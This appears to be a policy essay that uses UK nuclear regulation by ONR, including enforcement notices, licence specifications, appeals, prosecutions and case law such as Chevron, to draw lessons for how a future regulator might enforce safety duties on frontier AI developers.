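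ONR set out the remedy on a separate page, the *Schedule*. EDF had to consider the manufacturer's advice about changing the pitch of a screw thread on the valve's tail spindle, and apply it where necessary to every valve of the same or similar design. It also had to ensure that those valves were made of the correct material and had no other significant defects, and to consider any other advice from the manufacturer or supplier. Alternatively, EDF could put things right by "any other equally effective means".

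This final option keeps the goal-setting approach within an order. EDF knew one way to comply, down to the thread on a spindle, and could propose another. The schedule still contains several open-ended terms, such as "appropriately considered", "where necessary" and "significant". A hostile company could have disputed each of them, but a dispute over whether a valve needs a new spindle is much easier to resolve than one over whether a maintenance system is adequate.

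In a letter to ONR dated 29 February 2024, EDF fully accepted the need for every action. By 26 March it had fitted newly designed components to the valves in the steam systems of both reactors and, with the manufacturer, had reviewed 55 old technical instructions for anything it had missed. EDF kept the original thread on similar valves in the feedwater systems. Its *Completion of works associated with ONR Improvement Notice ref. ONR-IN-23-004* (2024) justified this by saying that those valves wear little in service and have a large margin of strength.

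So EDF used the discretion that "where necessary" gave it, and ONR was satisfied. After discussions, plant visits and checks on a sample of the evidence, ONR (2024) confirmed compliance on 25 April, five days before the deadline, and closed a linked Level 2 regulatory issue. The episode took four months. It is good evidence that a clear notice helps a willing company, but much weaker evidence about a company that would gain by delay, because EDF had idle reactors and a strong reason to get them running safely again.

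### What recent notices rest on

Most of the improvement notices from 2024 to 2026 with a known legal basis rest on workplace-safety law, not on licence conditions:

- Heysham 1, January 2024, for the steam valve: pressure systems regulations and the 1974 Act.
- Dounreay, February 2024, for the storage of alkali metals: the 1974 Act, regulations on hazardous substances, and Licence Condition 4(2), as set out in ONR's *Nuclear Restoration Services complies with improvement notice* (2025).
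- Sellafield, two notices in 2024/25 for exposure to nickel nitrate: regulations on hazardous substances.
- AWE Aldermaston, December 2024, for the damaged explosive component: the 1974 Act and regulation 5(1) of the Management of Health and Safety at Work Regulations 1999, as reported by Pashby (2024), in *Improvement notice served after explosive component damaged at nuclear weapon facility*.
- Dounreay, 2025, for an incident involving heavy equipment: the same 1999 Regulations, according to The Construction Index.
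- Hunterston B, with a deadline in March 2026, for unsafe electrical cabling: the 1974 Act and the Electricity at Work Regulations 1989, according to ONR (2026).
- Sellafield, 2026, for steel ropes that fell from a crane: regulation 7 of the 1999 Regulations, on competent supervision, according to ONR (2026).

Only one of these eight notices cites a licence condition. ONR served five more notices on contractors at Hinkley Point C in December 2025, all under fire safety law.

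Notices about valves, cables and chemicals do not show that ONR could enforce "adequate arrangements" for training or emergencies against a company that resisted. Most of these notices also followed an incident, so the inspector could point to visible evidence, such as a rope on the ground or steam in a turbine hall. An AI regulator would often want to act before anything had visibly gone wrong.

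ONR has used some notices to enforce open-ended duties, though. The Dounreay notice of 2024 enforced Condition 4(2), which bars a licensee from storing nuclear matter except under adequate arrangements, although other laws also supported the notice. Regulation 5(1), which ONR used against AWE, is almost as open, requiring "appropriate" arrangements for managing safety. The shortage of licence-based notices doesn't mean that licensees always comply. Sellafield became more willing to report breaches of approved procedures in 2024/25, and ONR judged most of them minor and took no action. More serious breaches can lead to a letter and a regulatory issue, as Hartlepool's did. Industrial accidents are also a large part of the danger on these sites, and at the former Magnox power stations ONR now considers industrial hazards more important than nuclear ones.

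### Specifications that outlived their reactors

Specifications can also be hard to withdraw. The last reactor at the Magnox stations, Britain's first generation of nuclear power plants, closed in 2015, but requirements that ONR and its predecessors had specified for running the reactors stayed in force. Condition 1 of the licence provides for withdrawing approvals, directions and consents, but not specifications, so there was no established way to end the specifications.

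ONR took legal advice and in 2021 introduced a template for withdrawing specifications one at a time, each with its own assessment report. In 2024 Nuclear Restoration Services, the company decommissioning the sites, found that almost 100 old specifications and associated approvals still applied. ONR then used its powers under the Nuclear Installations Act directly to withdraw 98 instruments across ten sites with one assessment and one letter. It estimates that this saved inspectors and the company hundreds of hours of work.

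ONR judged that the old instruments no longer contributed to safety, but the company still had to comply with them. Each specification had clarified a general duty for a working reactor, but none was set to end when the reactor stopped operating. Nuclear plants change slowly, so this took decades to become a nuisance. AI models change much faster, and instructions written for one generation of models could become useless within a year or two. An AI statute would need a power to withdraw specifications, and ideally each would have an expiry date so that the regulator had to decide whether to renew it.

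### Prosecution and the Sellafield case

ONR can prosecute in England and Wales, but in Scotland it recommends prosecution to the public prosecutor. A prosecution must be in the public interest and have enough evidence for a realistic prospect of conviction. ONR can prosecute a company whether or not the company has already received a notice or direction.

After a falling two-tonne counterweight seriously injured a scaffolder at Dungeness B, EDF and its contractor Trillium Flow Services pleaded guilty to breaching the general duty to protect people who are not their employees. The court fined EDF £533,333 and Trillium £100,000. The injury made the failure hard to deny even though the duty was open-ended.

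The cyber-security case against Sellafield Ltd is closer to what an AI regulator might face, because the prosecution did not depend on anyone being hurt. ONR prosecuted the company under the Nuclear Industries Security Regulations 2003 for failings between 2019 and 2023. In June 2024 Sellafield pleaded guilty to three charges. One was for breaching its approved security plan by not ensuring adequate protection of sensitive nuclear information on its IT network. The other two were for failing to arrange required annual checks by authorised testers, one on its IT systems and one on the technology that operates its plant. ONR found no evidence that anyone had exploited the weaknesses. In October 2024 Westminster Magistrates' Court fined the company £332,500 and ordered it to pay about £53,000 in costs.

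Two of those charges could be proved with little more than dates. The third used the word "adequate", but it was based on a plan that Sellafield had written and ONR had approved. Because Sellafield pleaded guilty, the court never had to decide how much protection would have been adequate. The fine was tiny for an organisation that spends more than £2 billion a year, although Sellafield is publicly owned and a bigger fine would have come out of public money. A fine would have to be much larger for a private AI developer to notice it.

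### The choice for an AI regulator

In the earlier example of the developer that cut short its safeguard tests to meet a launch date, a letter would be the quickest response, and the developer could not appeal against it. A cooperative developer might well finish the tests, but a hostile one could ignore the letter, since it would not need the regulator's consent for its next model in the way that EDF needs ONR's consent for a reactor. The letter could still help to prove that the developer knew of the concern.

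To issue an improvement notice, the regulator would have to conclude that the developer had already broken the law, which is hard to establish when the duty is vague. The developer could also release another model before the fourteen-week deadline. Allowing "any other equally effective means" would be sensible in a field with few settled methods, but two sets of model safeguards are far harder to compare than two valve designs.

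A specification looks better suited to the problem. Without alleging a breach, the regulator could require named tests on any model above a stated level of capability, with the results due two weeks before release. But the regulator must know what to ask for. If the tests missed the real danger, the developer could reply that it had done as it was told. This is a good reason to use specifications for testing, record-keeping and disclosure, where the regulator can say fairly precisely what it wants, and to leave the design of safeguards to the developer.

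Some cases would be too urgent for that. A direction could order a developer to suspend access to a model running on its own servers, but it could not recall copies that people had already downloaded, so for open-weight models it would have to come before release. The test for a prohibition notice would also need rewriting, because "risk of serious personal injury" suits a loose counterweight better than a model that might help an attacker some months later. Developers would have most reason to fight an order to stop, since each day of delay could cost them a lot of money. Requiring consent before release would put the burden of persuasion on the developer, as it did on EDF at Hunterston B, but that amounts to licensing frontier models, which Parliament would have to support.

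Prosecution would work best when the developer had disobeyed a specification or direction, or had departed from a safety framework that the regulator had approved and the law required the developer to follow. If the regulator began by prosecuting a developer for "inadequate" safeguards, a criminal court would have to define "inadequate" for the first time, and the developer would have a strong incentive to contest the definition.

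## Appealing and defending an enforcement decision in the UK

How a company can challenge an ONR decision depends mostly on which instrument ONR used. If ONR serves an improvement notice, the company can ask a tribunal to look at the facts afresh, and the appeal suspends the notice. If ONR issues a specification or direction under the licence, the company can only ask a court to decide whether ONR acted lawfully, and it has to comply in the meantime. A regulator that expects a legal challenge therefore has a reason to prefer a licence power, even when a notice would require the same thing.

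| Route | Time limit | Who decides | What they decide | Effect on the order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Appeal against an improvement notice | 21 days | Employment tribunal | Whether the notice was right on the facts | The appeal suspends it |
| Appeal against a prohibition notice | 21 days | Employment tribunal | Whether the notice was right on the facts | It stays in force unless the tribunal suspends it |
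| ONR's internal appeal, for licence instruments and some other decisions | 21 working days | Normally the Chief Nuclear Inspector | Whether ONR followed its own process and the Regulators' Code | It stays in force unless ONR suspends it |
| Judicial review, mainly for licence instruments | Three months at most | High Court, or Court of Session in Scotland | Whether ONR acted lawfully, rationally and fairly | It stays in force unless the court suspends it |
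| Defence to a prosecution | None, since the company is answering a charge | Magistrates, or a judge and jury (a sheriff or jury in Scotland) | Whether the company is guilty | The trial doesn't affect it |

### Appeals to an employment tribunal

Under Schedule 8 to the *Energy Act 2013*, an inspector can use an improvement notice to enforce a licence condition as well as most safety legislation, though not regulations made purely for nuclear security. An appeal against the notice goes to an employment tribunal, which mostly hears disputes between workers and employers. The tribunal can cancel, confirm or change the notice, and may appoint assessors. So if ONR served a notice alleging that a licensee's emergency arrangements were not "adequate", and the licensee appealed, an employment tribunal would have to decide whether they were.

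*The Energy Act 2013 (Improvement and Prohibition Notices Appeals) Regulations 2014* first set the 21-day limit for appeals and counted it from the day the company was given the notice. The current limit is in *The Employment Tribunals (Constitution and Rules of Procedure) Regulations 2013*, as amended, and runs from the day the inspector sends the notice. The limit moved to these regulations because the committee that writes the tribunal's rules has no power to set time limits (Courts and Tribunals Judiciary, *Joint ET Presidents letter to user groups*, 2024). A tribunal can accept a late appeal only if the company could not reasonably have appealed in time.

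Three weeks is a short time to prepare for a technical dispute, but the company doesn't need its whole case ready by then. *Challenging HSE enforcement*, by the health and safety lawyers Forlin and Appleby, advises lodging a brief appeal to protect the company's position, since it can amend its grounds later and withdraw at any time.

A company can easily delay an improvement notice by appealing. The appeal suspends the notice until the company withdraws the appeal or the case is finally over, and the company doesn't first have to show that it has a good argument. But *Notice of appeal*, HSE's guide for its own inspectors, points out that a company that withdraws its appeal after the original deadline may be in breach immediately. If the tribunal upholds the notice instead, it can set a new deadline. The regulator also takes a risk if it backs down, because an inspector who withdraws a notice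 under appeal may face a claim for costs.

A prohibition notice, however, deals with danger, so the company must obey it while appealing unless it persuades the tribunal to suspend it. In both kinds of case, the losing side can appeal further only on a point of law.

### Challenges to licence instruments

Companies cannot appeal to a tribunal against a consent, specification or direction, but they can use ONR's *Decision Review and Appeals Process* (2023). This process also covers decisions to refuse a licence, approvals of security plans and the conduct of an investigation up to the decision on prosecution. It does not cover prosecution decisions, ONR's advice or its responses to consultations. It also excludes improvement and prohibition notices, because the tribunal deals with those.

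ONR encourages the company to talk first to a director who had no part in the decision, and then to the Executive Director of Regulation. If that fails, the company can ask the Chief Nuclear Inspector for a formal review, which normally takes up to 60 working days. The Chief Nuclear Inspector can appoint outside experts, and someone else handles the review if the Chief Nuclear Inspector made the original decision. ONR publishes the outcome, with redactions if necessary, and charges the company for the review if the appeal fails.

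This is a check on procedure. If ONR followed its processes and the Regulators' Code, the government's code on how regulators should treat businesses, the Chief Nuclear Inspector may not change the decision. Even if an appeal succeeds, ONR may just follow the correct process and make the same decision again. A company that thinks a specification is technically wrong would gain little from appealing unless it could also find a flaw in how ONR decided on the specification.

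The remaining route is judicial review. In England and Wales, the company needs the court's permission to proceed and must apply promptly, within three months at the latest. ONR's internal appeal can take longer than that. If the company uses its full 21 working days and ONR then takes 60 more, about 16 weeks will have passed. A well-advised company would probably start court proceedings to protect its position, or ask for more time, while the internal review continued.

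The company has to show that ONR misunderstood its powers, acted unfairly or reached a decision no reasonable regulator could have reached. The judge does not decide whether the specification was the best one, and judges are reluctant to call a decision unreasonable when it depends on expert prediction. In *R (Mott) v Environment Agency*, the Court of Appeal held in 2016 that the agency had acted rationally in sharply restricting a man's salmon fishing on the Severn, although the science was disputed. He still won, because cutting his catch to 23 fish a year without compensation had breached his right to property under the European Convention on Human Rights, and the Supreme Court agreed in 2018. An AI developer ordered to withdraw a valuable model would surely try the same argument. The developer would find it harder to win if the order was temporary or applied to the whole industry.

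### Evidence the inspector did not have

A tribunal that looks at a notice afresh must decide whether to consider facts that came to light after the notice was issued. British courts disagreed about this for several years, and the answer matters for any regulator that must act before it has full information.

In December 2012 HSE inspectors found exposed electrical conductors in a high-voltage room on a building site in Leeds. The equipment indicated that the conductors were dead, and the inspectors believed it. But the contractor, Rotary Yorkshire, had no records to prove it, and nobody on site that day was authorised to check. An inspector served a prohibition notice closing the room. A test the next day confirmed that the conductors had been dead all along.

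The tribunal upheld the notice after about four days of evidence but changed its wording. The inspector had written that the conductors could be made live, which the tribunal thought very unlikely, so it wrote instead that they were exposed and could not be proved dead. In *Rotary Yorkshire Ltd v Hague (HM's Health & Safety Inspectors)* (2014), the High Court reversed the tribunal's decision and cancelled the notice, partly because the inspector could have ordered everyone not to disturb the room until someone had tested it.

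In 2015 the Court of Appeal restored the notice. According to Burges Salmon's (2015) summary, the question was whether there was a risk on the facts the inspector knew at the time, and the commercial harm of appearing on a public register was irrelevant. In the judgment itself, Lord Justice Laws also included facts the inspector ought to have known. He reasoned that an inspector may be right to act on an apparent danger even if it turns out there was none.

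The UK Supreme Court ended this approach after less than three years, in *HM Inspector of Health and Safety v Chevron North Sea Limited* (2018). The case began in April 2013, when inspectors visited an offshore installation and decided that corrosion had made the stairways to the helicopter deck unsafe. One of them served a prohibition notice. Chevron appealed, and that July it had the metalwork taken ashore and tested. All of it passed the British Standard strength test except one panel, which an inspector had damaged by hitting it with a firefighting axe to see how corroded it was.

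The tribunal said that if it had considered only what the inspector knew or should have known, it would have upheld the notice with modifications. But it also considered the test results, found that there had been no risk of serious injury, and cancelled the notice. The Scottish appeal court agreed and declined to follow the Court of Appeal's approach in the Leeds case.

All five Supreme Court justices agreed too. Lady Black wrote that an appeal is "not against the inspector's opinion but against the notice itself". A tribunal can therefore consider any evidence about the situation when the inspector served the notice, including evidence nobody had at the time. She added that without this rule, a company could prove that the danger had never existed and still be bound by the notice, because an inspector has no power to withdraw a prohibition notice that took effect at once.

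She thought inspectors had no reason to become timid, since losing an appeal on new evidence is no criticism of the original decision. The notice also protects people until the appeal is decided, and a company that disobeys it commits an offence even if a tribunal later cancels it. This argument is convincing for prohibition notices, but an improvement notice gives people no such protection during an appeal.

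*Chevron* concerned a notice under the 1974 Act, but the Energy Act's appeal provisions are so similar that the decision very probably applies to ONR's notices too. In *HSE appeals*, Gunnyeon (2018) read the decision as allowing expert evidence in appeals against both types of notice. A determined company and regulator can also litigate for years. In *Chevron*, nearly five years passed between the notice and the final judgment.

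### New test results on an AI model

Suppose an AI regulator with a similar power forbids the release of the model whose developer cut short its biological-weapon safeguard tests. The developer appeals and spends the next four months testing. If the results show that the safeguards were already strong enough on the day of the order, a tribunal following *Chevron* could cancel the order, however sensible it was at the time. The regulator would lose the case but would have obtained the tests it wanted before release.

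Test results used in an appeal must concern the model as it was when the regulator acted. If a developer improves the safeguards and then tests the improved version, good results show that the danger is over. That is a reason to let the developer release the model, but it doesn't prove that the order was wrong. Evidence of the original condition is easier to preserve in AI than on an oil installation, where steel keeps corroding. A developer can store an exact copy of the model and its safeguards, and the regulator should insist that it does so as soon as a dispute starts.

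Safety tests on models are also less conclusive than strength tests on steel. Testers may fail to get dangerous help from a model because it can't give any, or because they didn't try hard enough. The developer would have far more computing power and staff for this work than the regulator, and could run many tests and rely on the most favourable. Under *Chevron*, the tribunal can consider unfavourable results too, so the regulator could ask it to order disclosure of the rest. The regulator could also keep looking for evidence itself, as HSE tells its inspectors they may do after an appeal.

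The regulator would not lose an appeal just because the harm was unlikely. In the Leeds case, the High Court accepted that even a remote risk of serious injury can justify a prohibition notice if the risk is more than fanciful or trivial. The judge relied partly on *Railtrack v Smallwood*, a 2001 decision about a notice issued after the 1999 Paddington rail crash, while no trains were running on the line.

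The regulator is more likely to win an appeal if it alleges that the developer released a model without finishing the tests its duty required than if it alleges that the model is dangerous. Later tests may show that the model wasn't dangerous, but good results don't change the fact that the developer released it before finishing the required tests. A notice for unfinished tests would normally be an improvement notice, though, which the developer could suspend by appealing. The regulator might then win only after the developer had retired the model.

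### Why open duties have held up in criminal cases

British courts have long enforced "reasonably practicable" duties, partly because they make the company prove that doing more was not reasonably practicable. In *Edwards*, the 1949 case behind the gross disproportion test, a section of unsupported underground roadway collapsed and killed a miner. The National Coal Board argued that it could not be expected to shore up every roadway in its mines. It lost because it had not shown that the cost of supporting the section that collapsed was out of proportion to the risk there. The court also said that a mine owner has to weigh risk against cost before an accident, not afterwards.

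Section 40 of the Health and Safety at Work Act applies the same principle to prosecutions. Once the prosecution has proved that the company failed to achieve what the duty requires, the company has to prove that it was not reasonably practicable to do more. The company only has to show that this is more likely than not, whereas the prosecution has to prove its part beyond reasonable doubt.

The Court of Appeal upheld section 40 in *R v Davies* (2002), where a convicted employer argued that it breached the presumption of innocence. The court said that the employer had chosen to carry on a regulated activity and was in the best position to know what precautions had been possible. Both reasons apply at least as strongly to a frontier developer. The court also relied on the offence not carrying a prison sentence. Parliament made prison a possible sentence from 2009, so an individual director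 may now have a better argument than Davies did. The change helps a company much less, because a company can't be imprisoned.

In *R v Chargot* (2008), a man died when the dumper truck he was driving overturned on a farm, and nobody knew exactly why. His employer complained that the prosecution had not identified what the company had done wrong. The House of Lords, then the highest court, held that the prosecution didn't have to, because the 1974 Act requires employers to achieve a result. The prosecution only had to prove that the worker had been exposed to a real risk. The defendants then had to show that they had done all that was reasonably practicable.

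This puts a prosecutor in a very strong position, and AI legislation could do the same by requiring developers to ensure, so far as is reasonably practicable, that their models do not expose people to serious risk. But in *Chargot* the death was good evidence of the risk. A prosecutor who acted before anyone was hurt would still have to prove that the model created a real danger, and the developer would probably concentrate on disputing that.

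In *Commission v United Kingdom* (2007), the European Commission argued before the EU's Court of Justice that the phrase "so far as is reasonably practicable" limited employers' duties more than an EU directive on safety at work allowed. The court dismissed the case because the Commission had not shown that the phrase was incompatible with the directive. The Commission had complained that the duty was too weak, and nobody asked the court whether it was too vague, so the judgment is not a general endorsement of the British approach, although people sometimes cite it as one.

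Section 40 does not reverse the burden of proof for most licence conditions. It applies to duties limited by what is practicable or reasonably practicable, and the usual condition requires "adequate arrangements" with no such limit. ONR would therefore have to prove beyond reasonable doubt that the arrangements were inadequate. The case for reversing the burden is better under the few conditions that refer to what is reasonably practicable, such as Condition 34, which requires the licensee to contain radioactive material so far as is reasonably practicable.

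An approved code of practice could partly fill the gap. According to *Nuclear Regulation*, the government's explanatory notes to this part of the Energy Act, a defendant in a criminal trial that departed from a code has to prove it complied with the law in some other way. But codes explain "relevant statutory provisions", which Schedule 8 lists separately from licence conditions, so a licensee could argue that a code can't reverse the burden of proof for a licence condition. Parliament could avoid this problem in an AI statute by saying that codes apply to every duty, including those in a licence.

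### The banks' challenge to broad principles

The closest British precedent for a rich industry challenging broadly worded duties comes from finance. Banks had sold millions of customers payment protection insurance, meant to cover loan repayments if the borrower fell ill or lost their job. Many customers did not understand the insurance or could never have claimed on it. In August 2010 the Financial Services Authority (FSA), then the industry's regulator, told firms how to handle complaints about past sales. *FSA wins landmark judicial review on PPI mis selling* (2011), a note from the barristers' chambers Fountain Court, put the cost to the industry at between £1.1 billion and £3.2 billion.

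The FSA relied partly on its eleven Principles, which are about as general as a nuclear licence condition. One requires firms to treat customers fairly. The FSA also had detailed rules on selling insurance. The British Bankers' Association argued that a bank that had followed those rules could not owe compensation for breaching a Principle on the same subject.

Mr Justice Ouseley rejected this in the High Court in *British Bankers Association v The Financial Services Authority* (2011). He called the Principles the "ever present substrata to which the specific rules are added". The rules required a written summary of the policy but did not control how a salesman talked about it. The FSA could use the Principles to say that a salesman who described the benefits should also explain the drawbacks. Nor did any specific rule forbid selling a policy to someone the seller knew could never claim on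 it. The judge thought these gaps showed why general duties have to continue alongside detailed ones, and he noted that the industry itself had not wanted a comprehensive code.

An AI developer would very likely make the bankers' argument after completing every test a regulator had specified. Ouseley's reasoning suggests that a developer that knew of a danger the tests did not cover would still have to deal with it under the general duty. However, as the FSA accepted, a regulator can't use a general principle to contradict its own specific rule. The FSA's case was also helped by its having stated in its handbook for years that the Principles could require more than the detailed rules did.

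The banks had a lot of money at stake and some of the best barristers in the country, and they lost on every ground about eight months after the FSA published its policy. The FSA welcomed their decision to accept the judgment. The banks did gain something from the litigation, because while the case was pending the FSA clarified that a sale with one of its listed failings was not automatically a breach. But the case was about complaints and compensation, not criminal guilt. The banks also did not pursue a legal certainty argument, which would be an AI developer's most serious objection to an adequacy duty.

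### The argument from legal certainty

English law accepts that people should be able to find out what is forbidden before a court punishes them for it. Article 7 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which British courts apply through the Human Rights Act 1998, contains a similar principle. A developer prosecuted for "inadequate" safeguards could argue that no code defined the word, no court had interpreted it, and leading companies disagreed about good practice. The argument would be stronger if the regulator had changed its guidance since the model's release.

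Arguing that the duty is too vague would not get it struck down, because British courts can't cancel an Act of Parliament on that ground. They can interpret it narrowly, or declare it incompatible with the European Convention on Human Rights, which leaves it in force until Parliament changes it. They could quash a licence condition, since ONR writes those, but the test is hard to meet. In *Fawcett Properties v Buckingham County Council* (1960), the House of Lords held that a planning condition would be void for uncertainty only if it had no sensible meaning that anyone could work out. A condition requiring "adequate arrangements" for training has such a meaning, even if people disagree about how to apply it.

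Courts have also accepted vague wording in criminal law. In *R v Misra* (2004), two doctors convicted of manslaughter argued that nobody could know in advance what counted as "gross" negligence, and the Court of Appeal disagreed. The European Court of Human Rights took a similar view in *Cantoni v France* (1996), where a supermarket manager argued the legal definition of a medicine was too unclear. The court held that a law can be foreseeable even if people need legal advice to understand it, which large AI companies are especially well placed to get, and that professionals can be expected to take special care over the risks of their work.

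The developer's best chance would be to win on the facts of its case. In *R v Rimmington and Goldstein* (2005), the House of Lords held that the old offence of public nuisance was clear enough to satisfy Article 7. But it quashed the conviction of a man who had posted salt to a friend as a joke about anthrax, because the prosecution had not proved that he should have known it would leak at the sorting office. A court could likewise acquit the first AI developer to be prosecuted and leave the duty in place.

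## How often nuclear licensees contest enforcement, and whether AI developers would contest more

The leading British cases on safety notices involve a building contractor, an oil company and a railway company. None involves a nuclear site licensee. Licensees may accept ONR's decisions, or they may settle disagreements before anyone appeals. ONR publishes good figures on the action it takes, but very little on how companies respond.

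### What ONR has served

The Chief Nuclear Inspector's annual reports count enforcement in years that run from April to March.

| Year | Decisions to prosecute | Directions | Prohibition notices | Improvement notices | Fire safety notices | All formal action | Enforcement letters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022/23 | 1 | 4 | 7 | 12 | None listed | 24 | 43 |
| 2023/24 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 7 | 4 | 17 | 58 |
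| 2024/25 | None listed | 1 | None listed | 9 | None listed | 10 | 33 |

ONR took between 6 and 12 formal actions a year in the four years before these, 37 in total, according to a chart in its 2024 report. The same chart shows 25 for 2022/23, but that year's own table adds up to 24. The 2024/25 total excludes two prohibition notices that police forces served on ONR's behalf for unsafe transport of radioactive material.

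The peak in 2022/23 came partly from inspectors serving several notices over a single incident, because they found failings at more than one contractor or site. ONR had also begun serving notices on companies that had not properly assessed the radiation risks of transporting radioactive material. The rule requiring those assessments dated from 2019, and ONR reasoned that everyone should have known about it by then. After three years to learn about the rule, companies had little basis for objecting when inspectors enforced it.

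Some of these notices went to non-licensees. Six of the 19 notices in 2022/23 and four of the 12 in 2023/24 concerned transport rules, which also apply to hauliers and other firms with no site licence. In 2024/25 one notice went to XPO Transport Solutions after a dropped vending machine badly injured an employee's legs at Dungeness B.

ONR published its report for 2025/26 on 8 October 2026. The chief nuclear inspector wrote in it that the industry was operating safely but that performance "remained variable", according to nuclear-news' *Nuclear regulator says sector safe and secure but calls for stronger leadership* (2026). Announcements and published notices from that year show that licensees received at least three notices, though the full total may be higher:

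- EDF received one over an incident at Hartlepool in May 2025, with which it has complied (ONR's *EDF complies with improvement notice*), and the one over electrical cabling at Hunterston B.
- Nuclear Restoration Services received a fire safety notice in July 2025, which gave it until 30 September to comply and told it of its right to appeal (ONR (2025)).

ONR also took fire safety action against Bylor, the joint venture doing the main civil construction at Hinkley Point C, with improvements due by 30 June 2026. According to FPA's *Nuclear regulator raises fire safety concerns over Hinkley Point*, the inspector said ONR had taken account of similar findings from earlier inspections.

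The last column of the table is the most relevant to adequacy duties because it shows that few notices rest on licence conditions. ONR's tables for 2022/23 and 2023/24 name licence conditions only under enforcement letters, in a category that also includes conventional safety. That category covered 30 letters in the first year and 44 in the second. A company cannot appeal to a tribunal against a letter. Even a complete count of appeals would therefore be weak evidence of whether licensees accept ONR's view of what "adequate" means, because ONR rarely puts that view into a form they can appeal against.

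### What is known about appeals

The number of times nuclear licensees have contested ONR's enforcement is unknown. ONR's enforcement tables have no column for appeals. ONR (2021) answered a freedom of information request for several years of figures on notices, prosecutions and enforcement staff, but neither the request nor the answer mentioned appeals. A web search for appeals by licensees against ONR notices found no tribunal decisions. This is weak evidence that there have been none, because the search did not cover tribunal records, court judgments or ONR's other freedom of information releases, and a company that withdraws its appeal before the hearing may leave no judgment to find. The same is true of judicial reviews. ONR could probably provide the number in response to one well-drafted request.

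More is known about prosecutions. In four that ended between April 2022 and March 2025, all six defendants pleaded guilty, counting Sellafield Ltd twice. Sellafield was prosecuted once over its cyber security and once over a fall from a scaffolding ladder, for which the court fined it £400,000. The other two cases were against Devonport Royal Dockyard and its contractor Kaefer, over a fall aboard a Royal Navy ship, and against EDF and Trillium, over the counterweight at Dungeness B.

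A company may plead guilty even if it disagrees with the regulator, because English courts reduce a sentence by up to a third for an early plea. EDF's fine of £533,333 is two-thirds of £800,000, which would fit a full reduction. A more informative case may follow, as ONR has announced that NNB Generation Company, which is building Hinkley Point C, will appear before magistrates with the contractors Bouygues and Laing O'Rourke.

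A minister's written answer to Parliament gives old but fairly complete figures for workplace safety in general (Hansard, 1984).

| Year | Notices | Appeals | Share appealed | Appeals that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1975 | 7,599 | 30 | 0.4% | 0 |
| 1980 | 15,863 | 89 | 0.6% | 4 |
| 1981 | 15,334 | 196 | 1.3% | 8 |
| 1982 | 15,986 | 220 | 1.4% | 11 |
| All eight years, 1975–82 | 110,040 | 868 | 0.8% | 47 |

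Employers appealed against fewer than one notice in a hundred over the period, and about one appeal in twenty succeeded. But appeals more than doubled between 1980 and 1981 while the number of notices fell slightly, and the minister didn't explain why in the answer. The figures also predate *Chevron*, which has made it easier to win an appeal with new evidence, so today's rate could well be higher.

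Even a confirmed absence of appeals in the three years covered by the first table would not show that nuclear companies are unusually willing to comply. ONR served 40 notices in those years, counting prohibition, improvement and fire safety notices together. If companies appealed at the 1982 rate of 1.4%, the expected number of appeals would be about 0.6, and the chance of none would be about 57%. It would take around 216 consecutive notices without an appeal to show with 95% confidence that the nuclear rate was lower than the general one, which is 16 years of data at 13 notices a year.

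### Why licensees might not contest

Most employers in 1982 had no site licence to protect, yet they accepted more than 98% of notices. Low contest rates in the nuclear industry may therefore need no special explanation. Fixing a machine is often cheaper than contesting a notice, and the employers who did contest one usually lost or gave up. ONR may also be right most of the time. BEIS's *Office for Nuclear Regulation* (2022), a review by the government department then responsible for energy, drew on interviews with more than 40 people outside ONR and found that the regulator was respected for its technical ability.

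Nuclear companies do have their own reasons not to appeal, the most plausible being that they will need ONR's agreement for something else. The steam-valve notice at Heysham 1 is a good example. The station was due to stop generating in March 2024 when EDF asked ONR, in February 2023, to look at its case for running Heysham 1 and Hartlepool for longer. ONR found no significant new issues, and EDF extended both to 2026. ONR issued the notice in January 2024, and EDF complied by April. That December, after another ONR review, EDF extended both stations again, to March 2027. It has also asked for ONR's view on running Sizewell B until 2055 instead of 2035. An appeal over a valve would have gained EDF very little compared with these extensions. There is no sign that ONR would have held an appeal against the company, but EDF's managers would have had to consider the possibility.

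Licensees are also few, and they stay for decades. Britain had 37 licensed sites in 2025/26 (ONR, 2025), and EDF's generating company and Nuclear Restoration Services held 21 of them. Only three companies hold the licences for the civil power stations covered by the UK government's *10th CNS UK national report*, prepared under the Convention on Nuclear Safety. Several licensees are publicly owned, including Nuclear Restoration Services, Sellafield Ltd and AWE. If one of them took ONR to a tribunal, the public would pay much of the cost on both sides. This is a weaker explanation for EDF's behaviour, because its parent belongs to the French state, which has no particular reason to avoid challenging a British regulator.

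Talks before and after a notice probably resolve a lot of disputes. When ONR revised its enforcement model, one of its deputy chief inspectors briefed the Safety Directors' Forum, an industry group, and ONR (2019) assured companies that the change would not make enforcement tougher or softer. ONR has also trained the executive teams at AWE and Devonport in what a licensee has to do. After serving the notice on AWE about the damaged explosive component, inspectors visited regularly and held structured discussions until the company had complied, according to UK Defence Journal. ONR can also extend a deadline, so a company that only wants more time doesn't have to appeal.

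Avoiding publicity is a weaker reason not to appeal than it first appears. No nuclear operator wants a public hearing about safety, but ONR publicises its notices, so an operator that doesn't appeal still suffers some damage to its reputation. A company that thinks a notice is wrong may even appeal to clear its name. In the Leeds case, the contractor kept litigating long after a test had shown that the conductors were not live.

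The most worrying explanation for the low number of appeals is that ONR may ask only for what licensees are willing to do. A regulator that always gave companies the time they wanted would also face few appeals. In 2024/25 companies reported more than a thousand incidents, and ONR took formal action ten times. EDF's corporate centre has needed ONR's highest level of attention for cyber security since 2022/23. ONR did use security directions there, so it was not simply lenient, but it described its approach as balancing accountability with giving the company "space to develop and embed suitable arrangements".

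There is decent evidence against the view that ONR asks too little of companies. In November 2025 the Nuclear Regulatory Taskforce, which the prime minister had commissioned, published its *Nuclear Regulatory Review 2025* (2025), and the government accepted all 47 of its recommendations. According to ONR's summary in Innovation News Network's *Reforming nuclear regulation* (2026), the central finding was that regulation had become more process-heavy than the risks justified, safety cases had grown longer and more complex, and people had become too cautious. Regulation could still be both too process-heavy and too lenient, since ONR might demand a lot of paperwork that companies grudgingly produce while avoiding the expensive demands that they would fight. The review is also a reminder that a company can dislike how ONR regulates, never appeal, and see the system change anyway.

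Different records would support different explanations:

| If this keeps contests rare | The records should show |
|---|---|
| Licensees need ONR's later permission | Contractors and hauliers appeal more often than licensees |
| Public ownership | Private licensees appeal more often than Sellafield Ltd or Nuclear Restoration Services |
| Talks before service | Inspectors correct facts and deadlines in draft notices but keep the main demand |
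| Publicity | Companies file appeals and then withdraw them before a public hearing |
| ONR asks only for what is acceptable | Senior staff often go below the baseline after a licensee objects |

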